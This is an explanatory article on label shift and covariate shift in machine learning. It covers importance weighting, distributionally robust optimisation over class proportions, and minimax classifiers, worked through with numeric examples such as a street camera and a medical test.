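# Label Shift, Covariate Shift and Worst-Case Reweighting over Labels

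## Training averages, class losses and the idea of a worst case

Label shift and covariate shift are two ways in which the data a machine-learning model is used on can differ from the data it was trained on. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, as when an outbreak makes flu more common among a clinic's patients. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a driving system trained in daylight is used at night. Either change can make a model with a good test score perform poorly in use.

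One defence against label shift is to train the model against an adversary, an extra training step that raises the weight of the classes the model handles worst, up to some limit. The model then has to do tolerably well on every mix of classes within that limit. The general method is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and it is easiest to understand as a change to ordinary training, which minimises an average loss.

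### What ordinary training minimises

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label y from a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and returning the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters θ, often many millions of numbers, which are adjusted during training.

Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, ℓ(x, y, θ), which measures how badly the classifier does on an example. The simplest version is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. But a tiny change in θ almost never flips an answer, so the 0–1 loss is flat nearly everywhere and doesn't show which way to adjust θ. Training therefore usually uses a smooth substitute, cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm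 of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 if the network puts probability 0.9 on the correct class, and about 2.3 if it puts probability 0.1 there.

Ideally θ would minimise the expected loss over the whole population of future inputs. Nobody has that population, so ordinary training minimises the average over the n training examples instead:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ)

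This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), one of the two learning principles that Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* applies to reading handwritten zip codes.

With a million examples, computing the exact average before every small adjustment would be very slow. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a minibatch at each step, typically a few dozen or a few hundred random examples, and computes the gradient of their average loss, which is the direction in θ along which that loss rises fastest. It then moves θ a short way in the opposite direction and draws a new minibatch. Each minibatch gradient is noisy, but on average it equals the gradient of the full objective. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, which neural networks do not have), getting within ε of the best achievable average takes roughly 1/ε² gradient computations, however many training examples there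 are, according to *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020). This efficiency is hard for any other training objective to match.

### How a good average hides a bad class

The ERM objective has a second form, which Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, take as the starting point for their work on label shift. Group the training examples by class. Let p(y) be the share of class y in the training data (its label proportion) and L_y(θ) the average loss over the examples of that class (its per-class loss). Then

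(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i, θ) = Σ_y p(y) × L_y(θ)

The right-hand side only reorders the sum, but it shows that ERM weights each class by its share of the training set. Cutting the loss by 0.9 on a class with a 1% share improves the objective exactly as much as cutting it by 0.01 on a class with a 90% share.

Suppose a street camera's classifier has to tell cars from pedestrians, and its data contains 900 cars and 100 pedestrians. If it misclassifies 2% of the cars and 40% of the pedestrians, its overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks low despite the high error on pedestrians. With the same error rates on a street where half the objects are pedestrians, its overall error would be 21%.

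Rarity makes this worse, but a class can have a high error rate without being rare. Zhang and colleagues studied a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes of largely equal size. The overall error was about 24%, but the error on the worst classes was about 80%. The three worst were cassette player, maillot and water jug. All three appeared equally often in the training set, so evening out the class sizes would not have helped them. If a deployment drew a tenth of its images from classes with 80% error and the rest from the old mix, the overall error would rise from 24% to roughly 30%.

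Large accuracy gaps between classes persist in newer networks. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report a ResNet-50 with 100% accuracy on its best ImageNet class and 16% on its worst. They also sort the classes by accuracy and compare the easiest third with the hardest. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch reaches 88.5% on the easiest third and 52.6% on the hardest, while a newer transformer network with extensive pre-training reaches 94.5% and 62.7%. The newer model's overall accuracy is almost nine points higher, but its gap between easy and hard classes is still 32 points, compared with 36 for the ResNet-50.

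Some of the measured error on ImageNet comes from its labels rather than from the models. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a relabelling effort that gave several labels to images showing objects from several classes, with "race car" and "car wheel" among the pairs that often occur together. If a photograph has the single label "race car", a model that answers "car wheel" is marked wrong even if the wheel is visible. Per-class error rates on ImageNet therefore include both model mistakes and labelling problems, and the proportions probably vary a lot between classes.

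### Reweighting one sample to stand for another

If the new class proportions are known, there is a way to work out the loss under them without collecting new data. Write p for the training distribution and q for the target distribution, and let E_p and E_q stand for averages under each. Then

E_q[ℓ] = E_p[(q/p) × ℓ]

The ratio q/p is the importance weight. The identity holds because an average under p already multiplies each case by p, and the weight cancels that factor and puts q in its place. For the street camera, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the two sides are:

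- Directly under q: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21
- Under p with weights: 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) × 0.40 = 0.21

Each car counts as about 0.56 of an example, and each pedestrian as 5. One weight per class is enough here because cars and pedestrians look the same on both streets; in general, the weight also depends on the input. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, gives a ten-class example with the same weights. All ten classes are equally common in training, but automobiles make up half of the test data, so each training automobile gets a weight of 5 and every other training image a weight of 10/18.

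According to the same lecture, the identity holds only if p is positive wherever q is. If the training data contain no cyclists, no weighting can recover the loss on cyclists. Even when the condition holds, large weights make the estimates noisy. A random minibatch of 32 objects from the first street has three pedestrians on average, and about one batch in thirty has none. The weighted gradient is right on average but varies a lot between batches.

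Adding importance weights to the ERM objective fits the model to q. But the weights depend on q, and there is often no good way to know q before deployment. For a camera on a moving car, q does not even stay fixed.

### The learner and the adversary

DRO replaces the single target with a set of them. One chooses an uncertainty set U, containing every distribution one wants to be prepared for, and solves

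min over θ of max over q in U of E_q[ℓ(x, y, θ)]

This problem can be read as a game. The learner picks θ, and an adversary that sees θ picks the distribution in U with the highest expected loss. The learner's best choice is the θ for which that highest loss is lowest. The adversary is only a name for the inner maximisation. If U contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and the problem reduces to ERM. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to fit both methods into one framework.

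Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, which asks how much stock to order when one knows the mean and variance of demand but not its distribution. They place DRO between two older approaches, stochastic programming, which assumes that one distribution is correct, and robust optimisation. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the single worst outcome, which can be far too cautious. They write "ambiguity set" for what most of the machine-learning literature calls the uncertainty set.

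We can see what the game changes by comparing the earlier street camera classifier, A, with a second classifier, B, which is worse on cars but better on pedestrians.

| | Error on cars | Error on pedestrians | Overall error, 10% pedestrians | Overall error, 30% pedestrians | Overall error, 50% pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| Classifier B | 6% | 15% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |

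On the training mix, with 10% pedestrians, A has the lower average error, so ERM would choose it. Now let U contain every mix with up to 30% pedestrians. The worst mix in U for both classifiers is 30% pedestrians, where A's error is 13.4% and B's is 8.7%, so DRO chooses B. If the mix stays at 10% pedestrians, B's error is 1.1 percentage points higher than A's.

The choice depends entirely on U. The two classifiers perform equally well at a pedestrian share of about 14%, so if the adversary can raise the share to at most 12%, DRO picks A, as ERM does. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide whether 12% or 30% is the right limit, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A careless choice can reduce accuracy on the ordinary mix to protect against mixes that never occur.

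### Limiting the adversary

With L classes, the adversary chooses label proportions from the probability simplex, the set of all lists of L nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The simplex is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is in the simplex, but (0.7, 0.5, −0.2) is not, because it has a negative entry. An adversary that could choose any point in the simplex would put all its weight on the class with the highest loss, so in practice one usually wants to restrict it to a smaller region.

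Scarf's approach was to fix a mean and a variance. But very different distributions can share those, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, and a set of this kind lets in some that the data plainly rule out. Later work instead draws a neighbourhood around the training distribution, with a radius r that one can turn up or down. This needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and a common choice is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

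KL(π‖p) = Σ_y π(y) × log(π(y)/p(y))

The KL divergence is zero when π and p are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is 0.15 for a shift from the first street's (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), and 0.51 for a shift to (0.5, 0.5). The order matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense; swapping π and p in the second case gives 0.37. It is infinite if π gives any weight to a class that p lacks, so a KL limit rules out exactly the cases in which importance weighting fails. A radius of 0.1 around (0.9, 0.1) lets the pedestrian share rise to about 26%, which is enough for DRO to select classifier B.

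Under a KL limit, the adversary spreads its weight across the classes instead of putting it all on the worst one. Zhang and colleagues work through a case with three equally common classes whose losses are 1, 2 and 4. At a radius of 0.01, the most harmful proportions are about 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, which raise the average loss from 2.33 to about 2.5. The second class loses a little weight even though its loss is twice that of the first.

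A cap on individual weights is another kind of limit, and it leads to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases. The measure comes from finance, where α is usually 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) used it to choose portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Suppose ten examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 2 and 4. The mean is 0.8. The CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean of the worst two, which is 3.

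This is DRO with an adversary that gives the N examples weights summing to 1, each at most 1/(αN). Here the cap is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so the adversary does the most harm by putting 0.5 on each of the two largest losses. At α = 1 all the weights must be equal, which gives ERM. The adversary can put all the weight on the single worst example when α = 0.1.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a formula that removes the inner maximisation:

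CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/(αN)) × Σ_i max(ℓ_i − η, 0) }

The number η is a threshold, and only losses above it contribute to the sum. In the example, η = 1 gives 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 3, as it should. Because the sum is an ordinary sum over examples, stochastic gradient descent can minimise over θ and η together without first finding the worst examples.

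## Label shift and covariate shift defined and told apart

The choice of an uncertainty set depends on how the data may change. If everything about the distribution could change at once, the training data would be useless, so most methods assume that one part changes and another stays fixed. Label shift and covariate shift are the two most common assumptions of this kind. They are easy to confuse, and correcting for one can do harm when the other has occurred.

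### Two ways to split one distribution

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first version picks a label and then an input from that class. The second picks an input and then a label for it. Both hold for every distribution, but they suggest different things to hold fixed. With p for training and q for the target, the shifts are:

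| | What changes | What stays the same | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | q(y)/p(y) |
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | q(x)/p(x) |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) | often p(x) | q(y\|x)/p(y\|x), if p(x) stays the same |

Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and covariate shift is called "population drift" (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*).

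Concept shift means that the same input now has a different label, or the same label with a different probability. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into local and world news, where the same article can have different labels depending on where the newspaper is. The paper also requires p(x) to stay the same. Without this condition, concept shift and label shift would overlap, because label shift usually changes p(y|x) too.

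The weights in the last column are q(x, y) divided by p(x, y), with the factor that stays the same cancelled. Under label shift p(x|y) cancels, which leaves one number per class, as with the street camera, however complicated the inputs are. Under covariate shift p(y|x) cancels, which leaves a function over all possible inputs. For photographs, this function is a ratio of two densities in a space with many thousands of dimensions. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, call accurate estimation of this ratio one of the key issues in the field.

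### Why the best classifier changes under label shift

For the 0–1 loss, the best possible classifier returns the label with the highest p(y|x), so a shift can change this classifier only by changing p(y|x).

A medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the disease and negative for 90% of those who don't. The test result is the input x, and whether the person has the disease is the label y. If 1,000 people take the test at a clinic where the base rate is 10%, 90 of the 100 sick people test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy people. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease.

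During an outbreak the base rate rises to 40%, while the test works as before. Now 360 of the 400 sick people test positive, along with 60 of the 600 healthy ones, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 360/420, or 86%. This is label shift. The test is still positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so p(x|y) is the same, but p(y|x) has changed a lot.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability directly from the old one:

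q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y)

For a positive result, the disease gets 0.5 × (0.4/0.1) = 2 and health gets 0.5 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.33. Dividing 2 by their sum gives 86% again. A change in the base rate can also change which label is more likely. If the base rate fell to 5%, only 45 of the 140 positive results would come from sick people, so someone who tested positive would more likely be healthy.

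A model trained with ERM at the first clinic would keep reporting 50%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives case-control studies as an example of this problem. These studies recruit sick and healthy people in proportions the researchers choose, so a classifier trained on them outputs probabilities that are wrong for the general population. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), developers of medical scores often balance the classes on purpose. The paper's correction multiplies the odds by a factor that replaces the old base rate with the new one.

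How much label shift matters depends on how much the classes overlap. In the street camera example, the share of pedestrians rose from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of "pedestrian" by 9 for every image. The probability barely changes for a sharp photograph that was already 99.9% likely to show a pedestrian. For a blurred shape at dusk, it rises from 20% to 69%, so the best answer changes from "car" to "pedestrian".

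In the extreme case, the input fully determines the label. p(y|x) is then always 0 or 1, so multiplying the odds has no effect, and a label shift also satisfies the definition of covariate shift. Much of the older theory assumes this setting, with a labelling function y = f(x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that restriction because label noise and hidden causes are common in practice. When the label is random given the input, a label shift generally changes p(y|x) and is therefore not a covariate shift.

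### Why a rich model can ignore covariate shift

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same by definition, so the best classifier also stays the same, but training on the old inputs may not produce it.

With cross-entropy, the expected loss at a given x is lowest when the model outputs p(y|x). Any other output raises the loss by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The total loss is the average of these expected losses over x, and p(x) only determines the weight of each x. If the model is flexible enough to output p(y|x) at every x, doing so minimises the loss at each x separately, and therefore under every p(x).

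When a model is too simple to match the true relation everywhere, p(x) determines where it fits best. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line under squared error is y = x − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6. At x = 1.5 the true value is 2.25, while the first line gives 1.33 and the second gives 2.33. A model with an x² term could learn the correct curve from either range.

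Shimodaira showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that if the model family can't express the truth, the best weights in large samples are the density ratio q(x)/p(x). If it can, equal weights, which give ordinary maximum likelihood, are best. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice lies in between. Storkey similarly argues in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, that covariate shift is not an issue if the conditional model is true. In a later chapter, Kanamori and Shimodaira add that weighting removes the bias of a misspecified model in large samples but tends to increase the variance.

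The model must therefore be rich enough and also have enough training data where the new inputs fall. A large network trained only on daylight scenes may well be able to represent the right answers for night scenes, but its training data does not distinguish those answers from others.

The same argument does not show that a rich model is safe from label shift. However flexible it is, a model must give the same probability to sick and healthy people who have the same test result. The right probability depends on how many of each there are.

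### A changed base rate without label shift

Now let the input be a patient's age group. The risk of a disease is 5% for the young and 30% for the old, at every hospital. At the hospital that supplies the training data, 20% of patients are old. At the hospital that will use the model, 60% are. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Training: sick | Training: healthy | Target: sick | Target: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
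| Young | 40 | 760 | 20 | 380 |
| Old | 60 | 140 | 180 | 420 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 200 | 800 |

This is covariate shift, because the risk at each age is the same at both hospitals and only the mix of ages differs. The base rate in the bottom row doubles from 10% to 20%, but that alone doesn't make it label shift, which also requires the sick and the healthy to each keep the same mix of ages. Here, old patients rise from 60% to 90% of the sick and from 16% to 53% of the healthy. The correct weights are 0.5 for each young patient and 3 for each old one, whether sick or healthy.

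The original model's risks of 5% for young patients and 30% for old patients are still correct at the second hospital. If the staff there noticed the doubled base rate and wrongly applied the label-shift formula, they would raise these risks to 11% and 49%. The new risks would average 34%, but only 20% of the hospital's patients are sick.

A changed base rate does not identify the kind of shift, because label shift, covariate shift and concept shift can all change p(y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift "subtle", which seems fair, since the two look similar in a table of class totals.

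### Causes and effects

Knowing how the data arise can sometimes help distinguish label shift from covariate shift when class totals can't. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs, so there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change when the frequency of the causes does.

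Whether covariate shift or label shift is the natural assumption depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. When the input causes the label, as age contributes to disease, the mechanism is p(y|x). A change in the inputs doesn't change p(y|x), which gives covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example of the label causing the input. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. If a new batch of envelopes has more 7s in its postcodes, people still write each 7 as they did before, so p(x|y) stays the same and label shift is the natural assumption. The medical test is another example, since the disease produces the result. Schölkopf's later *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) remarks that many classifiers predict a cause from its effect in this way.

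If this idea is right, p(x) should hold no information about p(y|x) when the input is the cause, so extra unlabelled inputs should not help a learner. They may help when the input is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this prediction only against results from three earlier studies of learning with unlabelled data, and found support for it. That is some evidence that causal direction matters for learning, but it is about unlabelled data and not directly about shifts.

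There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the causal reading. The 2012 paper assumes a single cause and a single effect, with no hidden factor influencing both. It also notes that data on two variables cannot reveal which is the cause without further assumptions, such as that the noise is additive. And the mechanism can change even if it is independent of the cause. For example, new scanners can alter the images of a disease in the same year that the disease becomes more common. So when the label is the cause and new inputs look different, the paper's procedure first determines whether p(y) or p(x|y) has changed.

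Real inputs also tend to mix causes and effects of the label. A patient record may hold age, which affects the disease, and temperature, which the disease affects. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) finds that covariate shift then holds only if the new environment does not directly influence the effect features. A hospital whose thermometers read half a degree high would violate this condition. The paper describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption with causal content that people often leave implicit.

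What seems to me the most serious limit is the way people collect data, which can override the causal direction entirely.

 

Suppose researchers at the first hospital run a case-control study with 500 sick and 500 healthy participants. Old people are still 60% of the sick and 16% of the healthy, because the researchers sampled at random within each group. This is label shift, even though age is a cause of the disease, not an effect. In the study, 79% of the old participants are sick, compared with 30% of old patients at the hospital. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also creates shift by sampling, in training data for a model that works on tables. It keeps one causal process fixed and samples rows by label to get label shift, or by features to get covariate shift.

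Textbook examples can also blur the distinction. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y, and illustrates it with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons. But in this example y causes x, since the cat is a cause of its photograph. The example still satisfies the definition of covariate shift because a recognisable picture determines its label in either style. Importance weights would not help, however, because the training set contains no cartoons to weight.

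### Shifts that are partly both

Many real changes fit neither definition. A clinic's patients may get older in the same year that an outbreak raises everyone's risk. One way to model such changes is to assume that the importance weight is a product h(x) × g(y), which is called factorizable joint shift. Tasche shows that factorizable joint shift includes covariate shift (g = 1) and label shift (h = 1) as special cases, and that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

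In a two-class problem, the assumption means that the odds of disease change by the same factor for every input. Under covariate shift, that factor is 1. If an outbreak doubles everyone's odds, the risk rises from 5% to 9.5% for the young and from 30% to 46% for the old, and the age mix may also change in any way. An outbreak that affects only the young violates the assumption. For such cases, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) singles out some features, such as age, and lets the label frequencies change differently for each of their values. The remaining features, such as symptoms, must keep the same distribution among people who share both an age and a diagnosis.

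Images raise a different difficulty. A computer-generated car and a photographed car may share no pixel patterns at all, so p(x|y) can't be the same in both collections, and plain label shift fails. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, move the assumption from the raw input to a representation Z = g(x), usually the output of some layer of a network. Generalised label shift holds if

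q(Z|y) = p(Z|y) for every class y

Their example is handwritten digits from two collections, where the images differ but the contours of each digit might look about the same. A representation that maps every image to the same constant satisfies the definition but is useless for classification, so a useful representation must also keep the information that separates the classes.

The paper uses this idea to explain a failure in domain adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled data from the target. Many such methods train the network until its features have the same overall distribution in both collections. That goal is wrong if the class mix differs. If 10% of the objects are pedestrians in training and 50% in the target, identical feature distributions would make the classifier predict "pedestrian" equally often in both, so its error rates on the two collections must add up to at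 least 40%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead match the target features to training features reweighted by class. Across 100 tasks with different amounts of label mismatch, this improved two existing methods by averages of 6.55% and 2.25%.

They also prove a bound that bears directly on worst-case training. Under generalised label shift, a classifier that uses Z has the same error rate on each class in the training and target distributions. Its overall error on any mix of classes can't exceed its error on the worst class, so its training error and target error add up to at most twice its worst-class error. A low worst-class error on the training distribution therefore guarantees a low error on every class mix, but only if Z has the same distribution within each class in training and target data.

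### What happens when label shift holds only roughly

The standard example of label shift is a disease becoming more common, but even then p(x|y) rarely stays fixed. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive patients changed, but so did treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. They propose relaxed label shift, in which p(y) may change in any way but the distance between the old and new p(x|y) must be at most some small ε for every class.

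RLSbench is their test of how well domain adaptation methods handle this. It uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables. Each has natural differences between its parts, such as tumour images from different hospitals or satellite pictures from different regions, and these differences provide the change in p(x|y). The datasets have little natural change in p(y), so Garg and colleagues added some by resampling the target data at four levels of severity. They also included a version with no added shift. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of training and target data.

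Most of the 13 adaptation methods beat a model trained only on the source data when class proportions were stable, as they were in the benchmarks used to tune these methods. Under the most severe label shifts, the methods generally did worse than that model, except for Noisy Student, which trains on its own predictions for the unlabelled data.

Two simple corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. The second estimates the target's class proportions from unlabelled data and reweights the model's output probabilities to match. Together they often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. Older methods with these corrections also outperformed methods designed for relaxed label shift,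 including one of the reweighted methods from Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which often failed to improve on the baseline. No method was best in every case, but for text the best choice overall was the plain source model with reweighted outputs.

This is encouraging for using label-shift methods on imperfect data, since the estimators of class proportions have guarantees only under strict label shift but still helped without it. However, the changes in p(y) were artificial, and nobody measured ε. Garg and colleagues say that ε is hard to verify in practice, and that the success of the estimates depended on how p(x|y) had changed. The benchmark shows that the methods often tolerate moderate violations, but not how large a violation is too large.

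### What the data can settle

Someone deploying a model often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. These inputs can show that something has changed, but usually not what. In the hospital example, suppose the staff know only that 60% of the new patients are old. Under covariate shift, the base rate must be 20%. Under label shift, the share of old patients is still 60% among the sick and 16% among the healthy, so it can be 60% overall only if everyone is sick, which makes the base rate 100%.

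A base rate of 100% is absurd, but it is at least arithmetically possible. If 70% of the patients were old, label shift would be impossible, because no mixture of the two groups contains that many old people. Unlabelled inputs can thus sometimes rule out label shift. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the general condition that, under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the same class distributions in new proportions. Tasche gives an example with bell-shaped classes, where a target distribution with more peaks than there are classes can't be such a mixture. Unlabelled inputs can never refute covariate shift as long as they fall where there was training data, because every such p(x) is compatible with it.

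A perfect fit to the new inputs doesn't confirm label shift either. In one of Tasche's examples, the label is a number from a bell curve and the input takes one of two values. The share of the first value rises from 16% to 40%. Tasche ran a standard estimation procedure for label shift from three starting points. Each run matched the new inputs almost perfectly, but the three runs gave visibly different label distributions, and all of them differed from the one implied by covariate shift.

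This limits what automatic shift detectors can do. The test in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares how often a classifier predicts each label before and after deployment. On handwritten digits, it reliably detected mild label shifts and kept false alarms at the intended rate. But a positive result indicates a change in p(y) only if p(x|y) is fixed, and a change in patients' ages could also trigger the test. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states that, with a newer family of tests, one can attribute a detected change to p(y) if p(x|y) is fixed, and to p(y|x) if p(x) is fixed. Users of these tests have to assume one of these conditions, because the data do not establish either.

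A modest number of target labels helps far more. If the second hospital diagnosed 60 of its old patients, we would expect about 18 of them to be sick under covariate shift, and about 29 under a label shift to a 20% base rate. This difference is large enough to see in most samples of this size. More features require more labels, because comparing p(x|y) across many dimensions is much harder than comparing two age groups.

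*Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) formally tests the label shift assumption on a complete labelled dataset by checking whether the features have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same survival time. The p-value was 0.104, which the paper takes as support for label shift. This support is weak because a test can also fail to reject a false assumption when the sample is small or the test is insensitive. The test also needed target labels, which the paper's main method is meant to do without.

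When labels arrive slowly, practitioners can test a specific correction instead of the whole label-shift assumption. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) considers practitioners who already have a proposed correction, perhaps from a regulator or domain knowledge, and see the true outcomes one at a time. They can reassess the evidence for the correction after each outcome, without fixing the number of cases in advance. For estimating the size of a shift, the paper still recommends methods based on unlabelled data, provided there is enough of it and the classifier separates the classes well.

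## The worst case over label proportions

Correcting for label shift requires the new class proportions, or enough unlabelled data to estimate them. A worst-case method needs only a range of proportions that might occur. Under label shift, a fixed classifier keeps the same average loss on each class, so its overall loss under new proportions π is the sum of π(y) × L_y(θ). Training for the worst case therefore means solving

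min over θ of max over π in P of Σ_y π(y) × L_y(θ)

Here P is the uncertainty set, which now contains only label proportions. For a given θ, the inner maximisation depends on the data only through the loss for each class. The sum is also linear in π. Classifier A on the street camera has 2% error on cars and 40% on pedestrians, so each extra percentage point of pedestrians adds 0.38 points to the overall error.

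### Four ways to limit the adversary

If P is the whole simplex, training minimises the worst per-class loss. This is label group DRO, which treats each class as a group.

A milder option is to cap the weights. If no class may have a weight above 1/k, for a whole number k, the objective becomes the average of the k highest per-class losses, as Zhang and colleagues note. This cap is the same for rare and common classes. *Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) instead lets each class's share grow to at most 1/α times its training share, which gives a CVaR over classes rather than examples. With α = 0.25, the share of pedestrians could rise from 10% to at most 40%. The paper also describes a version with a separate α for each class, so that a rare class can grow by a larger factor than a common one.

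Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, use a box constraint, which sets a lower and upper bound on each class's proportion. They argue that experts can easily supply these bounds. For example, a doctor may know the highest plausible frequency of a disease. That seems right for two or three classes, but nobody could sensibly choose 2,000 bounds for ImageNet.

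A KL ball contains every π with KL(π‖p) ≤ r, so the only number to choose is the radius r. Zhang and colleagues centre the ball on the training proportions. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) allows any centre and uses equal proportions by default. The choice of centre can matter a lot when 90% of the training set is cars, because a small ball around (0.9, 0.1) doesn't contain (0.5, 0.5).

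The table shows the worst case under each limit for three equally common classes with losses 1, 2 and 4.

| Uncertainty set | Worst proportions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training proportions only (ERM) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.33 |
| KL ball, r = 0.01 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.40 | 2.51 |
| Box, each share between 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2.80 |
| KL ball, r = 0.1 | 0.19, 0.27, 0.54 | 2.90 |
| Cap of 1/2 on each weight (k = 2) | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 3.00 |
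| Whole simplex | 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 |

The sets also differ in which classes affect training. If the loss on one class falls slightly, the worst-case average falls by that amount times the class's weight. Under the whole simplex, only the worst class has any weight, so reducing the loss on the other two doesn't change the worst-case average. Under a KL limit small enough to prevent all the weight from going to one class, every class keeps some weight.

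### Minimax classifiers and equal errors

Statisticians and engineers studied this problem long before the era of large neural networks. A minimax classifier makes the highest per-class risk (expected loss) as low as possible. In *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) trained neural networks to be minimax classifiers, and also to meet a variant of the criterion based on regret. They alternated updates of the network with exponential updates of the class proportions, as AdvShift later did on ImageNet.

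Minimax classifiers often have equal errors on all classes. According to the abstract of *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions*, a rule with equal class risks is minimax when it maximises the Bayes risk, the lowest risk any classifier can achieve for a given class mix.

The earlier medical test is an example, because following it gives a 10% error on both sick and healthy people. If half the patients are sick, no other rule based on the test result has an overall error below 10%. Any other rule therefore has an error of at least 10% on one of the two groups, so following the test is minimax.

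The classes' risks can be unequal for two reasons. First, a very distinctive class may have a 2% error while the others are stuck at 20%, and raising its error would not lower theirs. Only the classes with weight in the worst mix need equal risks. Second, a classifier may be unable to balance the errors without randomizing its predictions.

Suppose the test's specificity is only 70%. Following the test gives a 10% error on sick people and 30% on healthy ones. The other three fixed rules (calling everyone healthy, calling everyone sick, or reversing the test) each have a worst error of at least 90%. But if the clinic follows the test and calls a random sixth of the patients who test positive healthy, the error is 25% on both groups. No rule can do better in the worst case, because 25% is the lowest possible overall error when a quarter of the patients are sick.

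This example shows a gap in the argument of Gilet and colleagues. They swap the minimum over classifiers and the maximum over proportions, citing the minimax theorem for a finite set of classifiers, but the theorem needs random mixtures of those classifiers. Without them, the minimum of the maximum here is 30% and the maximum of the minimum is 25%. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* computes a randomised classifier with nearly equal risks.

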